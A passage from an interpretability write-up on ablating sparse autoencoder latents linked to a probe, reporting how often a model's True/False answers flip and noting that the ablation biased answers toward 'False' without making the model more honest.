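Removing the most aligned latents took away more of the activation (13.9% of its length against 5.7%) and moved the probe's score about three times as far, but flipped about half as many answers. In a separate comparison, removing the 16 latents with the largest gradients also did poorly, flipping 5.4% of answers. Choosing latents by their contribution to the probe's score, which takes their activity into account, raised this to 17.6%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't due to broken output.

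Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False". In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed in that direction and 4 changed in the other, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation thus biased the model towards "False" without making it more honest. The percentages of flipped answers also can't be added across groups of latents as lengths can. Ablating the top 96 shared latents flipped 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because ablating the last 30 pushed answers in the opposite direction. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

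Ranking latents by alignment measures what the probe reads. A read share improves on this by using the model's own weights, but neither measure accounts for how often and how strongly the activations vary along a direction. Ablating a latent that never fires changes nothing, even if a later head would respond strongly to it, though steering along it might still work.
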